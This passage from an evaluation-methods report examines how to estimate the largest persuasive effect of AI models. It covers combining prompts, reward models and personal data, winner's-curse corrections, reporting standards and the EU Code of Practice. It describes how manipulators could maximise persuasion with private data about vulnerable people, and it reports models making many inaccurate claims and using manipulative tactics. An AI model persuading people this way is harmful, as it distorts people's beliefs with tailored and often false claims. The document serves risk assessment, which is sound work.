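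None of the persuasion experiments described here used the data a large platform has, such as private messages, years of searches and purchases, or records of which earlier arguments changed a person's mind. Such records could reveal debts, loneliness or a recent loss, which people may not mention to a chatbot or recognize as making them easier to persuade. Salvi and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems can also infer personal attributes without a questionnaire, from likes, posts and pictures. *Sensed but Not Told* adapts a model's persuasion to hidden physiological signals, which a person couldn't easily describe or conceal.

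How a model uses the data may also matter. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study in which users preferred models fine-tuned on their own preferences to models given information about them in a prompt. This suggests that adding a few facts to a prompt may be a weak form of personalization, although people can prefer a reply without being persuaded by it.

Ethical limits also make experiments underestimate what an unscrupulous actor could do. In a pilot for the five-day trial, the DeepMind team saw the model intensify the emotion in some conversations, and they rewrote the instructions for every group to stop it. That was the right decision for the participants, but a manipulator with data about someone's private troubles might deliberately have a model intensify the emotion.

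### The case that people respond too similarly

Richer data would add little if the largest possible gain from personalization is small, and there is good evidence that it is, at least for political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people's attitudes in its direction largely regardless of their starting beliefs, demographics or context. If a strong argument moves almost everyone in the same direction by a similar amount, the best message for the average person is close to the best message for each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small gain they found from personalization supports theories of this kind.

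A profile may also add less when a model gives a lot of information, because a long list of claims is likely to include some that suit any given person.

The argument is weaker when applied to everything an AI could do. People of different ages and parties responded alike, but responses may still differ along lines the researchers didn't measure. The experiments also concern policy questions, on which the same facts are relevant to everyone. A fraudster may plausibly gain much more from knowing that a target has just been widowed than a campaigner gains from knowing a person's party, but none of the experiments above tests this.

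Risk assessors can reasonably expect personalization with ordinary demographic data to add about half a percentage point to the effect of political persuasion. No comparable estimate exists for platforms with private records or for fraud, and using the same figure there would treat missing evidence as evidence of a small effect.

### How to test richer data

Researchers could test whether people differ enough for targeting to work by trying to persuade the same people many times. Each participant could have conversations on ten issues, with a randomly chosen strategy for each. If some people respond more to facts and others to stories, that difference should persist across issues, and the researchers could use half of each person's conversations to predict the best strategy for the other half. If no such pattern appears, better data about people would help little in choosing between those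 strategies, although arguments built on private facts could still work.

Testing rich data directly requires volunteers who agree to share something like their chat history. The evaluator could randomly divide them into three groups, all talking with the same model, which is instructed in every group to tailor its arguments. The model would have the person's own data in the first group, a stranger's data in the second, and no data in the third. Using the same instructions throughout means that they can't explain a difference between the groups, as they might explain the drop in advice-taking in the DeepMind trial. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the details have to be true of the person or whether any personal-sounding material would work. The third group is still needed because wrong details may annoy people, which would make correct ones look more useful than they are.

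With a standard deviation of 15.5 points, detecting a gain of 0.43 pp takes about 20,400 people per group, or £122,000 for two groups at £3 per conversation. If the argument for rich data is right, the gain should be larger, and detecting a gain of 2 pp would take only about 940 people per group. Such an experiment would be hardest to justify on the most vulnerable people, for whom private data might matter most, so even a careful study of willing volunteers may underestimate the effect on vulnerable people.

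## Combining methods and estimating the largest effect

An actor who wants the largest effect would use the best model, the best prompt, a reward model and personal data all at once. The gains from these methods are mostly known one at a time, each averaged over the others, so it is tempting to add them up. In the *Science* study, that means starting from the plain instruction and adding the gains from the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o, the reward model on commercial models, and personal data:

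8.34 + 2.29 + 3.50 + 0.63 + 0.43 ≈ 15.2 pp

The study's own estimate for the best combinations is 15.9 percentage points. The two figures are close partly by luck, because some methods have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and others probably have a smaller one.

### Why the separate gains don't simply add up

Several of the methods work at least partly by increasing the number of claims the model makes. If each doubling of claims has the same effect, as the 2026 experiments with human persuaders suggest, then going from 5 claims to 15 has more than twice the effect of going from 15 to 25. A method that adds ten claims therefore has less effect when another method has already added ten.

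The upper limit of an opinion scale can also make the combined effect of two methods smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose half of an audience starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and the other half at 90, and each method moves everyone by 10 points if the scale allows it. Either method alone has an average effect of 10 points. Together they move the first half by 20 points but the second half by only 10, so the average combined effect is 15 points instead of 20.

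Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoided this problem in the first conversations of their first study by using ten issues with moderate initial support, but they chose the 697 issues in the later studies for breadth. In the third study, the average rating after a conversation with an information-prompted model was 74.5 out of 100. The average person could still have moved further, but many individuals must have been close to the top of the scale.

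Methods can also strengthen each other. The table shows results from the third study, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data.

| Model | Effect with other prompts | Effect with information prompt | Claims per conversation, other → information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 pp | 10.4 pp | 3 → 11 |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 pp | 11.8 pp | 13 → 35 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 pp | 15.5 pp | 8 → 22 |
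| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 pp | 15.4 pp | 9 → 28 |

The information prompt increased the August GPT-4o's persuasive effect by about 1.9 pp, and switching from that model to GPT-4.5 added about 2.0 pp with the other prompts. Adding both gains to the August GPT-4o's 8.5 pp with the other prompts predicts 12.4 pp for GPT-4.5 with the information prompt, but the measured effect was 15.5 pp. The extra 3.15 pp (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 4.94) is the interaction between model and prompt. The second study found a similar interaction for GPT-4.5 (2.53 pp), but its confidence interval included zero. The interactions for the March GPT-4o (1.71 pp) and Grok-3 (0.95 pp) could also be due to chance.

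One explanation is that a model with more facts to offer benefits more from an instruction to offer them. When asked for information, GPT-4.5 made 14 more claims per conversation than it did without the prompt, while the August GPT-4o made only 8 more. But Grok-3 made 22 more, giving it the most claims of any model in the table, and it was still much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Inaccuracy may be the reason, since only 45% of Grok-3's claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 72% of GPT-4.5's. However, other results suggest that inaccuracy reduces persuasion only slightly.

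The study detected no interaction between the reward model and SFT (−0.26 pp, −1.11 to 0.60), but their combined gain could still be up to about a point less than the sum of their separate gains. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding the information prompt cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. Nobody could have predicted this from the average gains of the prompt and the model, so the only reliable way to learn what a combination does is to test it on people.

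### How the *Science* study arrived at 15.9 percentage points

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the methods independently, so their data include many combinations but few people in each. GPT-4.5 had about 5,200 conversations in the third study. Splitting these equally among eight prompts, with or without the reward model and with or without personal data, leaves about 160 per combination. The average of 160 conversations has a standard error of about 1.2 pp, which is too large to identify the best combination by picking the highest average.

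They therefore used a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data with simple questions, such as whether the model was GPT-4.5 or whether it had the information prompt, and predicts the average opinion change in each resulting group. Because later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the forest can pick up interactions without anyone specifying them. The procedure had five steps:

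1. Describe each conversation by its study, model, persuasion training or reward model, prompt, and use of personal data.
2. Divide the conversations into several parts, called folds.
3. For each fold, fit a random forest to the other folds and use it to predict opinion change in the one left out. These are out-of-fold predictions.
4. Select the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.
5. Calculate the persuasive effect that these 500 conversations actually had.

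They left out the first conversations of the first study, which covered a different set of issues.

The forest's inputs describe only how the researchers set up each conversation and include nothing about the participants. The 500 conversations therefore come from the most promising combinations, without favoring participants who were easy to persuade. These conversations make up less than 1% of the data, roughly as many as three complete combinations for a model such as GPT-4.5.

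| | All conversations | Best 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures are from the version that *Science* accepted. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported an effect of 26.5 pp on people who initially disagreed, and 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Other writers may still quote those numbers. In the accepted version, they also report that the effect on people who disagreed was 74.3% above average, which matches the old 26.5 pp. An effect of 26.1 pp would be about 72% above average.

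The share of inaccurate claims nearly doubled, and multiplying the averages suggests that their number rose from about one in a typical conversation to about seven in the best combinations. The increase in the total number of claims may also explain most of the persuasive gain. If each claim causes a 0.30 pp increase in persuasion, 16.9 more claims would account for 5.1 pp of the 6.5 pp difference.

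### What cross-fitting corrects and how much uncertainty remains

Predicting each fold from the others is called cross-fitting. It keeps a conversation's own result from affecting whether that conversation is among the best 500. Without it, a combination that happened to get easily persuaded people would look promising, and those people's results would then count as evidence that it worked.

The third study had 128 combinations of model, prompt, reward model and personal data. If all were equally persuasive and each average had a standard error of 1.2 pp, the three highest would exceed the true effect by about 2.8 pp by chance alone. The combinations did differ in persuasiveness, which would make this error smaller, but it could still have been a large part of the 6.5 pp gap.

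Cross-fitting doesn't remove sampling error from the final average. Hackenburg and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 15.9 pp, but their other results allow a rough estimate. In the third study, the effect of GPT-4.5 with the information prompt had a standard error of 0.71 pp, based on about 650 conversations. For 500 conversations, the standard error would be slightly under 0.8 pp, which gives a 95% interval of about 14.4 to 17.4 pp. The figure for people who initially disagreed is less certain because it rests on only some of the 500 conversations. If a third of the participants disagreed, its interval would be about ±3 pp.

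The choice of 500 also affects the estimate. A smaller number would limit the average to the best combinations but make it noisier, while a larger number would include weaker ones. Since the 500 probably span several combinations, the best of them may have an effect somewhat larger than 15.9 pp. Cross-fitting can't correct for such choices if researchers make them after seeing the results, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't describe this analysis as preregistered.

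Most of the 15.9 pp seems to come from the model and the prompt. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o averaged 15.5 and 15.4 pp across conversations with and without the other methods. The estimates aren't precise enough to show whether the reward model and personal data added anything.

The random forest could rank only the combinations that people had talked with. None of them included every method on the best model, because the researchers used SFT only on Llama models. A reward model that chose among several prompts, RL on real people's opinions, or a better model could have had a larger effect. The newer models averaged 13.9 pp with the information prompt in 2026, but this doesn't show that the maximum has fallen, because those experiments used different control conversations and issues.

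### The same maximum measured against five baselines

The average condition and the plain instruction both include weak models, and the supplementary results allow fairer comparisons.

| Baseline | Effect | Gap to 15.9 pp | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, all models | 8.34 pp | 7.6 pp | 1.91 |
| Average of all conditions | 9.4 pp | 6.5 pp | 1.69 |
| GPT-4.5 without the reward model, all prompts | 10.5 pp | 5.4 pp | 1.51 |
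| Plain instruction, commercial models in the third study | about 10.7 pp | 5.2 pp | 1.48 |
| March GPT-4o without the reward model, all prompts | 11.8 pp | 4.1 pp | 1.35 |

The 10.7 pp is the difference between two results from the third study. The information prompt had an effect of about 13.5 pp across the four commercial models, which was 2.81 pp more than the plain instruction. The 8.34 pp in the top row is an average across all three studies, including the early conversations with very small models that the researchers left out when they looked for the best 500.

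Someone who starts with a good commercial model and simply tells it to persuade could therefore gain about 50% from further effort, not 91%.

The gap between 15.9 and 9.4 pp is slightly more certain than the 15.9 pp itself, because chance variation in the control group would shift both numbers in the same direction. The gap has a 95% interval of about 5.1 to 7.9 pp. Among people who initially disagreed, the gap was 10.9 pp.

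### How much the winner's curse can add

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 conditions that all have a true effect of 9 pp, and measures each with a standard error of 1 pp. With the same m(k) as in best-of-k selection, the highest result will be, on average,

9 + 1 × m(40) = 9 + 2.16 ≈ 11.2 pp

Although every condition is equally good, the evaluator would seem to have found one that is 2.2 pp better than the rest, about the same as the real advantage of the information prompt. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the top-scoring condition's estimate would make the mistake look more convincing, but it would miss the true value about 64% of the time instead of 5%, because the top-scoring condition is the one whose estimate is most likely to be inflated by chance.

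The bias grows slowly with the number of conditions, from 2.2 pp with 40 conditions to 2.5 pp with 100. With 40 conditions, quadrupling the number of people per condition from about 240 to 960 halves the bias to 1.1 pp. The bias is also small when one condition is far better than the others, because luck then has little influence on which one wins.

The same problem also affects estimates for the most promising treatments in clinical trials and top-ranked models on leaderboards. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that applies to both.

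### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one group of people and measure its effect on another. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so in the example the second measurement would average 9 pp. The evaluator must report the second result even if it is lower, because reporting whichever is higher would bring the bias back.

An evaluator can split existing data in half, using one half to choose the best condition and the other to measure its effect. With 240 people per condition, each half would have only 120, so the choice would be less reliable and the winner's result would have a standard error of about 1.4 pp. Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently, because every conversation helps to choose in some rounds and to measure in another. But different rounds may choose different conditions, so the result describes the selection procedure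 more than any single prompt or model.

It is usually a better use of money to recruit new people only for the winner and a baseline. Measuring the gap between them to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,850 people per group, or around £11,000 in total at £3 per conversation. The 9,600 conversations used to choose the winner would have cost about £29,000.

This rerun is more convincing if the evaluator preregisters the condition, baseline, issues, outcome and number of participants. Preregistration prevents choices that a split sample still allows, such as dropping an issue on which the winning condition did badly. Testing new participants at a later date also shows whether the result depended on something in the news during the first test. The *Science* study relied on cross-fitting and didn't include such a rerun. If an evaluator retests several finalists and reports the best, the estimate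 is still biased upward, but by less. With three equally good finalists and a standard error of 0.7 pp, the bias would be about 0.6 pp.

### Correcting the estimate without new participants

A rerun may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn the model or the money has run out. The evaluator can then use shrinkage, which moves an extreme result towards the average of all the conditions:

corrected effect = average + [true variance / (true variance + error variance)] × (observed effect − average)

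Suppose the best condition has an observed effect of 15 pp and the average is 9 pp. The true effects have a variance of 4, and the measurement error has a variance of 1. Then

9 + [4 / (4 + 1)] × (15 − 9) = 13.8 pp

Four-fifths of the winner's lead is probably real. The evaluator can't observe the true variance, but can estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the observed effects, which here gives 5 − 1 = 4. In the earlier example with 40 equally good conditions, the observed variance would be about 1, all of it from error, so shrinkage would reduce the 11.2 pp estimate to about 9.

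In the petition study, about a third of the variance between the eight strategies was probably noise. Correcting for it would shrink the best strategy's estimated effect on signing from 23.7 pp to about 22.4 pp, closer to the average of 19.7 pp. The estimate of the noise is uncertain because there were only eight strategies.

Shrinkage treats every condition as a draw from the same population, which can be wrong. If 39 conditions use a small model and one uses a much better model, shrinkage pulls the estimate for that one too far down. The evaluator can reduce this error by shrinking each result towards the value predicted from its model and prompt instead of towards a single average.

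Another approach is conditional inference, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes. It estimates which true effects are plausible given that the condition was reported only because it beat all the others. The method works badly when the top scores are close. Suppose the winner scored 11.2 pp and the runner-up 11.0 pp, each with a standard error of 1 pp. Any winner had to score above 11.0 pp, so a score of 11.2 pp provides little information about the winner's true effect. The corrected estimate falls to about 7.9 pp, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 13 pp.

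A simpler solution is an interval wide enough to be valid for all 40 conditions at once. In this example it would run from about 8 to 14.4 pp, which includes the true value but is wider than necessary. Hybrid methods combine this interval with the conditional one to keep the result from becoming extremely wide. Bakshi and colleagues instead add some randomness to the choice of winner, which leaves more information for estimating the winner's effect. They report that their method chooses almost as well as taking the top results and gives shorter intervals than existing methods.

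*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that some earlier corrections require independent observations. Persuasive effects measured against the same control group aren't independent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by applying the correction to the treatment groups' average ratings and subtracting the control average afterwards. The paper's method can also give intervals for conditions that came close to winning, which helps an evaluator decide which of them to try on another model.

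### Plotting the effect against effort

Plotting the best effect found so far against the effort spent can help show whether the evaluator stopped while the effect was still rising, which a single maximum doesn't show. Effort can mean money, staff time, computing or the number of conversations, depending on what limits the actor the evaluator is imitating. Each point should come from a new measurement of both the best condition at that stage and the baseline, which should stay the same throughout.

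Without fresh measurements, the curve would be misleading even if the search had achieved nothing. The table uses the example where every condition has a true effect of 9 pp and each result has a standard error of 1 pp.

| Conditions tried | Average highest result | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 pp | 9 pp |
| 5 | 10.2 pp | 9 pp |
| 10 | 10.5 pp | 9 pp |
| 20 | 10.9 pp | 9 pp |
| 40 | 11.2 pp | 9 pp |
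| 100 | 11.5 pp | 9 pp |

The highest result rises steeply at first and then more slowly, just as it would if effort brought real but diminishing gains. An evaluator could conclude from this curve that the search had worked and was nearly complete.

A rough comparison of the *Science* results also suggests that the effect levels off. In the third study, the plain instruction produced an effect of about 10.7 pp across the commercial models, and the information prompt raised this to 13.5 pp. Using that prompt with GPT-4.5 gave 15.5 pp, and the best combinations in the whole study reached 15.9 pp. The successive gains were therefore 2.8, 2.0 and 0.4 pp.

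However, the order of the steps affects the curve's shape. If the evaluator had switched to GPT-4.5 first, the switch would have added only about 0.4 pp, and the information prompt would then have added about 4.4 pp. This assumes that the plain instruction performed about as well relative to the other prompts on GPT-4.5 as it did on average across the four models. The last step is also too uncertain to show that the curve is flat, because it compares two estimates with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 pp, and half of the conversations behind the 15.5 pp estimate already used the reward model.

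If a curve based on fresh and precise measurements levels off, continuing with the same methods, model and audience would probably gain little. But the curve can't rule out a jump from a method nobody has tried. Better scaffolding produced such a jump for GPT-4 Turbo in the computer security test described earlier, and a curve drawn from successive attempts at better prompts might have looked flat just before that.

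The measured effect could stop growing because the methods can't make the model any more persuasive, because many participants have reached the top of the rating scale, or because people can't be persuaded any further. Looking separately at people who initially disagreed helps to identify a problem with the scale, since they have more room to move. If their opinions keep shifting while the overall average stays flat, many of the other participants have probably reached the top.

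It is harder to tell whether the methods are exhausted or the audience has reached a real limit. Several teams could work independently, for example one on prompts, one on RL and one on personal data, each with its own curve. If the curves level off at very different heights, the lower ones reflect the limits of a method. If they all level off near the same height, a limit in the audience is more plausible, although a shared model might still be holding all the teams back.

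## Reporting the largest effect and its limits

An effect of 15.9 pp is hard to interpret without a description of the search that produced it. Someone deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards needs to know whom the evaluators were imitating, what they tried and how precise the result is. Other evaluators need the same details to repeat the test on the next model.

### What a report should contain

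A report should start with the actor, because the actor determines which methods belong in the test. It should also state the outcome's unit and when the outcome was measured. "An effect of 12 points" could mean 12 points on a rating scale just after a conversation, 12 more signatures per 100 people, or 12 more pence out of every pound of a bonus.

A report should give the typical effect alongside the maximum, both measured with the same model and audience. For most purposes, the typical effect is that of a model simply told to persuade. If the report makes claims about everyday chatbot use, it should also give the effect of an assistant with no side to argue. It should give the model's release date as well as its name, because two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 percentage points in persuasive effect.

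The list of methods should include those that failed and those that nobody tried. If a report doesn't mention RL, readers can't tell whether it added nothing or the evaluators never tried it, and an untried method leaves much more room for a larger effect. The report should also give the number of conditions tested, because of the winner's curse, and the effort spent, because "we optimized the prompt" could describe an afternoon's work or a £77,000 search.

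Readers also need a confidence interval, the result of a rerun with new participants, the share of conversations in which the model tried to persuade, and the accuracy of its claims. The share of attempts lets readers tell refusals from a lack of ability, and accuracy matters to anyone who has to persuade truthfully.

### A sample report from the *Science* study

The table fills in these items for the best conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

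| Item | What the study supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A well-funded group with open models, access to commercial ones and about 56,000 past conversations | Which actor the combined result is meant to represent |
| Model | Probably GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o, judging by their separate results | The make-up of the best 500 conversations |
| Audience and issues | British adults on Prolific, 697 political issues | Other countries, people nobody is paying |
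| Outcome | Average of three 0–100 ratings, just after one conversation | Any effect on actions |
| Largest effect | 15.9 pp | The confidence interval (other results suggest about 14.4 to 17.4 pp) |
| Typical effect | 8.34 pp with a plain instruction, 9.4 pp in the average condition | The effect of an assistant with no side to argue |
| Methods | Eight prompts, SFT, a reward model, personal data | What RL, selection across prompts, repeated conversations or private records would add |
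| Number of conditions | 128 in the third study, probably a few hundred in all | The exact total |
| Effort | 76,977 participations from December 2024 to May 2025, or about £230,000 in pay at £3 each | Staff time and computing |
| Confirmation | Cross-fitting | The result of a rerun with new participants |
| Attempts | No rate in the main text | How often each model tried to persuade |
| Accuracy | About 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate | How persuasive the same conditions would be with only accurate claims |
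| Duration | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month | How long the effect of the best conditions lasts |

Many of the gaps exist because Hackenburg and colleagues were mainly comparing methods, and estimating a maximum for a risk assessment was a small part of their work. They published their code and replication materials, so someone could probably fill in some of the right-hand column, such as the make-up of the best 500 conversations, without running a new experiment.

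The missing rerun is probably the most important gap for a risk assessor. Running it would cost only about £11,000 in participants' pay, roughly 5% of the pay for the whole study.

### Wording that claims too much

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the 15.9 percentage points as the effect of a "maximal-persuasion AI". A reader could take this to mean that no AI could be more persuasive, but the researchers leave the upper limit to future work.

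| Claims too much | Stays within the evidence |
|---|---|
| The upper bound on AI persuasion is 16 points. | The best conditions tested had an effect of 15.9 pp. Untested methods may do better. |
| AI can change the minds of 16% of voters. | Just after one conversation, paid British participants rated the position 15.9 points higher on average than the control group did. |
| Optimizing a model makes it 69% more persuasive. | The best conditions had a 69% larger effect than the average condition, which included weaker models. |
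| GPT-5.2 can't promote conspiracy theories. | GPT-5.2 didn't try to promote the theory in 79% of conversations, so its score doesn't show how well it could. |
| The effect of AI persuasion is temporary. | Most of the effect faded within months in the experiments that checked. Nobody followed up the best conditions. |

Calling the largest measured effect an "upper bound" can be defensible for a particular actor with less access and skill than the evaluators, but the report has to name that actor and explain why the evaluators' search was more thorough than the actor's would be.

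### What the EU asks developers to report

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is close to an official standard for these reports. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the most advanced models, and developers who sign it must assess each of these models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

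Signatories commit to elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, and to matching the skill of people who might misuse the model. Testing persuasion with only a plain instruction arguably falls short of this commitment, because other prompts and reward models have produced larger effects in published experiments.

Before releasing a model, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report has to explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities, and it has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. They also have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which is similar to reporting both a typical effect and a maximum.

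The chapter has no specific rule about the winner's curse. It calls in general terms for adequate samples and repeated runs, but a developer could still report the best of 40 prompts without saying how many it tried or retesting the winner.

The European Commission gives 20 business days as an example of the minimum time evaluators should have for most risks. That is enough to compare prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 9,475 conversations in three weeks. But the experiments in their *Science* study took more than five months, which included collecting training data, building a reward model and testing it. A developer who starts from nothing and stops after 20 business days would probably have to leave out the slower methods, such as training a reward model.

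Signatories must also add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, but the chapter doesn't specify its size. An example shows why this is hard. Suppose a developer measures an effect of 9 pp without the information prompt and requires extra safeguards above 12 pp. In the third experiment of the *Science* study, the information prompt had an effect between 22% and 48% larger than the other prompts, depending on the model. Applying these figures gives

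9 × 1.22 ≈ 11.0 pp

9 × 1.48 ≈ 13.3 pp

The model falls below the threshold with the smaller margin and above it with the larger one, so the developer can't add a margin instead of testing the prompt. Neither figure accounts for methods other than prompting.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules underlying the Code took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later. The newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reports 29 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta hadn't signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

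The details of testing for manipulation are still unsettled. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by the digital-policy project CADE, a taskforce of signatories spent part of its third meeting on how to define realistic scenarios, such as manipulation through chatbots, apps or widely distributed AI-generated content. Until signatories agree on the scenarios, each company has to choose its own actor when "matching the misuse actor".

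### What developers publish

Companies already describe elicitation for some other dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about one recent model each.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described elicitation methods such as giving the model tools, allowing many attempts or using versions trained not to refuse. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI research and deceptive behavior. None of the entries in the Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions manipulation or persuasion, although OpenAI didn't specify which of its evaluations used some of the methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The comparison dates from November 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

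In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when its models need extra protection. The threshold covers models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, but the framework doesn't define "substantially" in percentage points.

The company then included manipulation results in the model card and the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The later paper by Akbulut and colleagues added data on how often the model used manipulative tactics, detailed results for each topic and country, and the test materials. Readers who had only the release documents would have had much less information for judging the test.

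The researchers compared two sets of instructions but didn't search for the most persuasive method, so their results show neither how persuasive the model is by default nor how persuasive it can be made. The similar effects on policy views show only that one set of manipulative instructions added little to the effect on those views.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework, which plays a similar role to Google DeepMind's, had originally rated models' persuasiveness on a four-step scale. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. These may reduce harm, but they don't estimate how persuasive a model could be if someone got around them.

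OpenAI has also signed the EU Code, which requires an assessment of harmful manipulation regardless of what the company's own framework covers. The AI Office normally receives unredacted reports on these assessments, but signatories publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Some developers may therefore have measured how persuasive their models can be made without outsiders being able to see the results.

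| Source | What the evaluators did to make the model persuasive | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* | Compared prompts, training, a reward model and personal data | A typical effect and an elicited maximum |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Used one strategy chosen from earlier research for each outcome | The effect of one good condition |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Compared two sets of instructions | Two prompted effects |
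| Eight developers, in the comparison by the Future of Life Institute | Listed no elicitation for manipulation | No elicited effect |

### Guidance from evaluation organizations

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute recommends choosing a suitable baseline, deciding on the type of analysis and running a pilot. Its researchers report negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. They also use elicitation to estimate what actors with different skills and computing power could achieve.

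The institute cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. If the trend in the *Science* study holds, that much extra computing power would add about 1.1 to 2.1 pp of persuasion. The information prompt alone added 2.29 pp, so elicitation seems to matter at least as much for persuasion as for the abilities that research measured. The trend is uncertain, however, so this comparison is too.

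In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to separate failures that a little more work would fix from limits of the model, and to adjust the score for the fixable ones. Separating them is harder in persuasion than in programming. An evaluator can see from a transcript that the model failed a programming task because it couldn't find a file. But when a person's opinion doesn't change, the evaluator usually can't tell from the transcript whether a better argument would have worked. In persuasion tests, the main fixable failures an evaluator can see are refusals and half-hearted replies.

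### Whether anyone would have these conversations

The strongest objection to reporting a laboratory maximum is that almost nobody would sit through the conversation that produced it. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at the University of Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In their *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhongren Chen and colleagues as early evidence for the same concern about long, fact-filled conversations.

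The objection affects which method is best as well as how large its effect would be. Roughly,

average effect on everyone contacted = share who have the conversation × effect of the conversation

Suppose 2% of the people contacted would have a short, pleasant chat that shifts their opinions by an average of 9 pp, but only 1% would have a dense one that shifts them by 16 pp. Across everyone contacted, the short chat changes average opinion by 0.18 pp and the dense one by 0.16 pp. A campaign would do better with the less persuasive chat, and both effects are far smaller than the laboratory results.

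Some evidence suggests that people willingly continue these conversations. Participants in the *Science* study stayed for seven turns on average, even though they earned a fixed fee and could leave after two. However, they had already agreed to take part in a paid study, so their behavior is a poor guide to how many strangers would answer a message from a campaign.

Scarce attention can also make the maximum effect more important, because an actor who pays a lot for each conversation has good reason to make it as persuasive as possible. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. If elicitation made each conversation 1.7 times as effective and changed nothing else, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to about $28 to $44.

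Some actors already have people's attention. A shopping assistant talks to customers who came for advice, and an AI system asking a supervisor to approve its work doesn't need to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The attention objection is strongest against claims about mass persuasion through unsolicited messages, and much weaker for a chatbot people choose to consult.

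Developers could replace some of this guesswork with data on how people use their models. The EU taskforce discussed in July 2026 how such data could inform risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Until such data are public, evaluators should report the effect per conversation separately from any estimate of how many people would have such a conversation, because multiplying a measured effect by a guess gives a number that looks more certain than it is.

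### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their experiments with human persuaders. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people, or about 69%, answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table shows the effects for those who returned.

| Persuader | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
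|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 pp |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 pp |

AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4), but about 85% of its original effect had disappeared. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up.

The effect can't keep fading as fast as it did in the first month of the *Science* study. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten, but the follow-up found about 15%. Most of the effect seems to disappear in the first weeks, but a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues.

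If the effect of the best conditions in the *Science* study faded in the same way, it would shrink from 15.9 pp to about 6 pp after a month and 2.3 pp after 5 to 10 months, but nobody has tested this. People might forget a long list of facts sooner than a single good argument, or they might remember the few facts that mattered to them.

How much fading matters depends on what the actor wants. A campaign can time its conversations for the week of an election, and a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable months later, but Save the Children had already received the money. For someone trying to change public opinion over several years, the effect after ten months matters much more than the immediate one.

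### What repeated contact might change

An actor could also talk to people more than once. Suppose each conversation has an effect of E, a share r of the total effect survives until the next conversation, and every conversation works as well as the first. After many conversations, the effect settles at

effect just after a conversation = E / (1 − r)

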